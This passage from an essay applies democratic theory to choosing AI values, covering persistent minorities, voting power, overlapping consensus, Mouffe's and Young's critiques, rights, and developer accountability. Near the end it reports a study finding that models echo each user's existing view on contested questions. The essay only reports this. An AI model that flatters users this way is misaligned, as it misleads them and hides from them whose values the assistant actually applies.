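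Ten objects that other groups can fall below that threshold too. Migrants or prisoners may suffer more from a single harsh law than a persistent minority does from many small defeats. People's interests may also coincide by accident, without anyone intending unequal treatment. Christiano replies that a persistent minority has no effective means of influencing decisions, which is a different problem from a bad result on one issue. This explains why repeated losses matter, but counting them won't identify every injustice.

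### Abizadeh's argument from the power of numbers

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that members of a persistent minority have less power as individuals, even when everyone has one vote. The main argument of *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) has five steps:

1. Democracy requires people to have equal power over decisions, and equal votes don't guarantee this.
2. A standard measure of voting power is the chance of casting the deciding vote if everyone else votes at random. It ignores how people actually vote, so it can't detect a persistent minority.
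3. People can exercise power together even if none of them is decisive. If three assassins push a car over a cliff and any two are strong enough, no single push is necessary, but each contributes.
4. People whose social position gives them the same preferences as a majority can expect to be on the winning side, whichever side they take. Abizadeh calls this the power of numbers.
5. Members of a persistent minority lack this power, so equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism.

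Abizadeh defines a persistent minority by its members' social position, such as their language, race or class. Under a definition based on opinions, libertarians and Bolsheviks who kept losing elections could also demand extra power.

The classic reply is that being in the majority is luck, not power. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) develops this reply with an imaginary electorate of 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 Black voters. In vote after vote, all the white voters support white supremacy and all the Black voters oppose it. A single white voter who switched sides would lose, and a single Black voter who switched would win. For both, voting yes contributes a little to the result and voting no contributes nothing, so their individual power is almost identical.

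Abizadeh's conclusion requires assuming instead that a white voter would switch only if something had changed every white voter's mind. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to crediting someone with power over the weather because he prays for rain only when rain is forecast. It usually rains after he prays, but it would have rained anyway.

They also describe a group of five voters in which the one who usually loses has more power. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Suppose voters 2 and 3 side with voter 1 a fifth of the time and with voters 4 and 5 the rest of the time. On Abizadeh's measure, a losing vote scores 0, and a winning vote scores 3 divided by the number of winning votes. The table shows what happens when voter 1 favours a proposal.

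| | Voter 1 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting their way | 20% | 80% |
| Expected score for voting yes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Expected score for voting no | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Voter 1 scores higher either way because voter 1 can sometimes cast the deciding vote and voter 5 never can. So individual voting power doesn't reliably identify the people who keep losing.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that people can have power without doing anything. A mafia boss has power if his henchmen guess what he wants and do it without being told. The voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example differ from the henchmen because they don't respond to the wishes of any one member of the majority. An AI developer's largest group of customers is a closer parallel to the boss. If the developer designs an assistant around what it expects them to want, they get what they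 want without answering a survey.

Ingham and Kolodny don't deny that the minority has a complaint, but they suggest that it may really be about preferences that go unsatisfied every time, oppressive policies, or the unequal power of the two groups as groups. The choice between these explanations matters to a developer because four people who always lose but share no social position aren't a persistent minority on Abizadeh's definition, even though their preferences go unsatisfied every time.

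Unsatisfied preferences are probably the better basis for AI, because developers can observe people's choices more easily than the social causes behind them. This basis would include the libertarians and Bolsheviks, but a proportional rule would give them influence in line with their numbers, which doesn't seem absurd.

### Whether equal votes are enough

*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), a critical blog post, replies that democracy was never meant to guarantee equal influence in practice. On its view, the purpose of democracy is self-government, which means that the majority gets what it wants, provided that everyone has the same political rights. The post accepts that members of a persistent minority may be justified in defying the majority, but denies that this makes them better democrats. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "democracy" means. An AI company can't rely on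 this reply, because the people who rate answers for it aren't governing themselves.

A stronger reply adapts a thought experiment from *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (Ingham 2018). Ingham imagines an election with decent candidates, well-informed voters and an honest count, in which majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever wins, a majority would have preferred someone else. It would be strange to say that no winner could be legitimate when nobody has done anything wrong. Ingham is arguing against the view that a result is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people, but a defender of majority rule could use the same reasoning against Christiano, arguing that if everyone behaves well, a result shouldn't lose its authority just because people's opinions happen to line up.

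One answer is to choose a procedure that would be fair whatever the pattern of opinion. Combining the proportional veto core with the Borda rule treats the two populations of ten differently without changing the procedure, so nobody has to declare a result illegitimate after seeing who lost.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that because people have many identities, frequent referendums decided by majority vote can, under certain conditions, ensure that no identity group loses every time, even without special protections. Like voting on many prompts, this could plausibly work where divisions cross-cut, but it doesn't help the smaller of two fixed camps.

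Extra protection can also remain in place after it is no longer needed. Mráz (2023) argues that permanent minorities should have equal political status, with as little departure from equal power as possible. This is another reason for a developer to review group weights regularly.

### Consensus or truce

A developer can look for principles that both sides accept instead of giving the losing side more wins. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who disagree deeply about religion and morality could share principles of justice through an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same political principles for different moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge beliefs.

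Rawls contrasted this with a truce, or *modus vivendi*, which each side keeps only because it can't win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers should uphold the true religion, so toleration was safe only while neither side could dominate. The test is whether a group would still support the arrangement after becoming much stronger. Malaysia's governing coalition did badly on this test, because Malay leaders compromised less as they needed fewer non-Malay votes.

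In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel applies Rawls's idea to AI. People won't agree on a single moral theory, but they might agree on fair principles for AI, and Gabriel suggests human rights as a possible basis. He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Someone behind the veil would expect an average of three wins out of five in either population of ten. But in the population with two fixed camps, they would have a 40 percent chance of winning none, which a cautious person would want to avoid.

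Cross-cutting divisions put people in a similar position in real life. Someone who doesn't know which side they will be on next time has a selfish reason to want a fair rule. Members of a fixed majority don't have this reason, so whether they accept limits on their power depends much more on their principles.

If 85 percent of each group supports a principle, the supporters may think it is right, or they may accept it as the best deal they can get. Approval ratings don't show which, so a high score in every group doesn't establish what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A developer could ask supporters whether they would still support the principle if most people shared their views, though people may not predict their own behaviour well. Rawls also warned against tailoring principles to whatever beliefs people happen to hold, which is close to what bridging does.

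### What agreement can leave out

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every consensus excludes somebody and rests on a particular balance of power. Presenting a consensus as what all reasonable people accept makes the losers' position look unreasonable and hides that someone won. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Mouffe proposes keeping disagreement open, so that opponents treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their views rather than as enemies. She still wants them to share a commitment to liberty and equality, while disagreeing about what these mean.

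Mouffe's warning applies well to some AI principles. If the public agrees that an assistant should be impartial, the assistant may decline to say whether abortion is wrong. People who wanted it to take a side then lose because of a principle that everyone appears to share.

Mouffe also argues that consensus politics can strengthen the far right. In Austria, one of Lijphart's classic cases, the two main parties governed together for long periods, which let the far-right Freedom Party present itself as the only real opposition. But far-right parties have also grown in countries without such coalitions, so consensus politics can explain at most part of their growth.

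Iris Marion Young was concerned with how people reach agreement. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she distinguishes external exclusion, where people are kept out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, where they take part but aren't taken seriously. Groups often favour calm, general arguments over personal stories or anger, which benefits people with more education. A consultation that asks for a well-argued paragraph may also benefit them. Young also pointed out that people can agree because they share an assumption that nobody questions. If everyone discusses how to prepare poor people for work, for instance, they may never ask whether there are enough decent jobs.

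Better design can partly meet Young's criticisms, for example by accepting stories or recordings as well as arguments. Her earlier book, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), went further and proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that directly affect them, such as a veto for women over reproductive rights policy. Like other vetoes for named groups, this one requires someone to decide which groups qualify and who speaks for them.

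In 2025, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and several co-authors criticized the assumption that rational people would agree on values if they had enough information and time to talk. They compare society to a patchwork quilt and want AI systems to follow the norms of different communities and settings, with institutions to manage the conflicts that remain. Their criticism applies less to Rawls, who expected moral disagreement to be permanent and sought agreement only on political principles.

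Like other forms of group autonomy, the quilt works best where divisions reinforce one another. When they cut across one another, as for someone who is a Catholic, a nurse and a heavy metal fan, the assistant has to decide whose norms apply to which question. The communities still need some common rules for dealing with one another.

### Rights that don't depend on the count

Suppose the ten people who take turns losing vote to let the assistant give a private person's home address to any stranger who asks. Each of the ten still wins as often as the others, but that doesn't protect the person whose address the assistant gives out. The objection that structure is irrelevant to basic rights is correct in cases like this.

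Christiano argues, as Ten describes it, that numbers don't matter here because we should compare one person's interest with one other person's at a time, instead of adding up many smaller interests. One person's safety matters more than one stranger's curiosity, however many strangers are curious. Christiano thinks that barring even one blameless citizen from voting in one or two elections would justify overturning a democratic decision.

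But rights settle only a small share of questions. They don't determine whether an assistant should swear or how blunt it should be about a bad novel, and people can lose on every such question without having their rights violated. People also disagree about what the rights are. Both sides of the abortion debate appeal to a right, so a developer can't avoid that disagreement by promising to respect rights.

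Not every demand a minority makes is a right. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes the US Bill of Rights, which protects individuals, from the Senate filibuster, which protects the interests of legislative minorities, and from rules that protect powerful groups such as armies. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) warns that some institutions can entrench authoritarian minorities. A well-organised lobby seeking special treatment from an AI developer might similarly call its commercial interests a right. Rights should therefore be a short list of fixed limits, and the structure of disagreement should matter for the questions those limits leave open.

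### How far the comparison with states holds

Christiano's argument is about when people have a duty to obey. Nobody has a duty to obey an AI assistant, so an unfair default is usually less serious than an unfair law. Christiano also argues that an equal say is particularly suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. Citizens of a modern state often do, but the stakes in an assistant's behaviour vary widely. A blind person who relies on it to describe images has more at stake in how it describes them than someone who uses it for recipes.

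The reasons for losers to accept a result don't all carry over either.

| In a democracy | In ordinary feedback collection |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting divisions spread losses among different people | The arithmetic is the same |
| Parties trade concessions | Annotators can't bargain with one another |
| Losers can win the next election | New ratings from similar people produce the same majorities |
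| Opponents may meet and persuade each other | Annotators work alone |
| Everyone learns who won | Annotators usually don't find out |

A developer can add some of the missing features. It could let participants put more of their votes on the questions they care about, or bring them together to talk, as the organisers of the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue did. Regularly replacing the members of a panel would give more people a turn at deciding, but it might not change the decisions. Mackie describes five voters arranged like the dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, and all six possible coalitions choose the same policy.

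Users can switch assistants or change the settings much more easily than citizens can emigrate. But people switch only if they notice a problem, and an assistant that tends to agree with them makes problems harder to notice. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model can represent many views across all its users while telling each user what they already think. In a small test of two models, since superseded, both tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons. The scoring depends on what counts as a good reason, which people may also dispute.

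Someone whose values lost out in training might therefore have many pleasant conversations about them and never learn that the assistant applies different values when it summarises the news or ranks job applicants.

Switching also helps only if the alternatives differ. A few developers serve a very large public, and the study of 21 models mentioned earlier found much less variation among models than among people. Leaving can also make matters worse for those who stay. If a minority makes up 40 percent of an assistant's users and half of them leave, the minority falls to 25 percent of the remaining users, and its share of their feedback probably falls too.

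### What a developer would have to show

Before a developer presents its principles as a consensus, it should be able to say who it asked. Anthropic's consultation left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. The results still have some value, but people outside those groups have little reason to treat them as something they agreed to. The developer should also consider people who don't use the assistant but are affected by what it does for others.

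The company should publish the proposals it dropped, with the level of support in each group and the reason for dropping them. A proposal may fail because hardly anyone wanted it, because groups disagreed about it, or because the company refused it. The losers may accept the first reason more readily than the other two, but they can't judge any of these reasons if they see only the final list.

The developer also needs to know whether the same people keep losing. Suppose 1,000 people each vote on 40 questions that all split 60 to 40. If their opinions on different questions are independent, each person will be on the winning side 24 times on average, and only about three people will be on it fewer than 16 times. If 50 people are, the developer should find out what they have in common, starting with how they voted.

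Finally, the people who lost need a way to contest the result before someone other than the team that produced it. Christiano suggests judging courts by whether they reliably strike down decisions that violate public equality and leave other decisions alone. A developer could judge an appeals panel similarly, by whether it corrects repeated exclusion without reversing every decision that someone dislikes. If a group still loses on nearly everything after an appeal, it has a strong claim to Christiano's other remedy, partial autonomy. For an assistant, that would mean letting the group's members decide how it behaves towards them when their choice doesn't affect anyone else.
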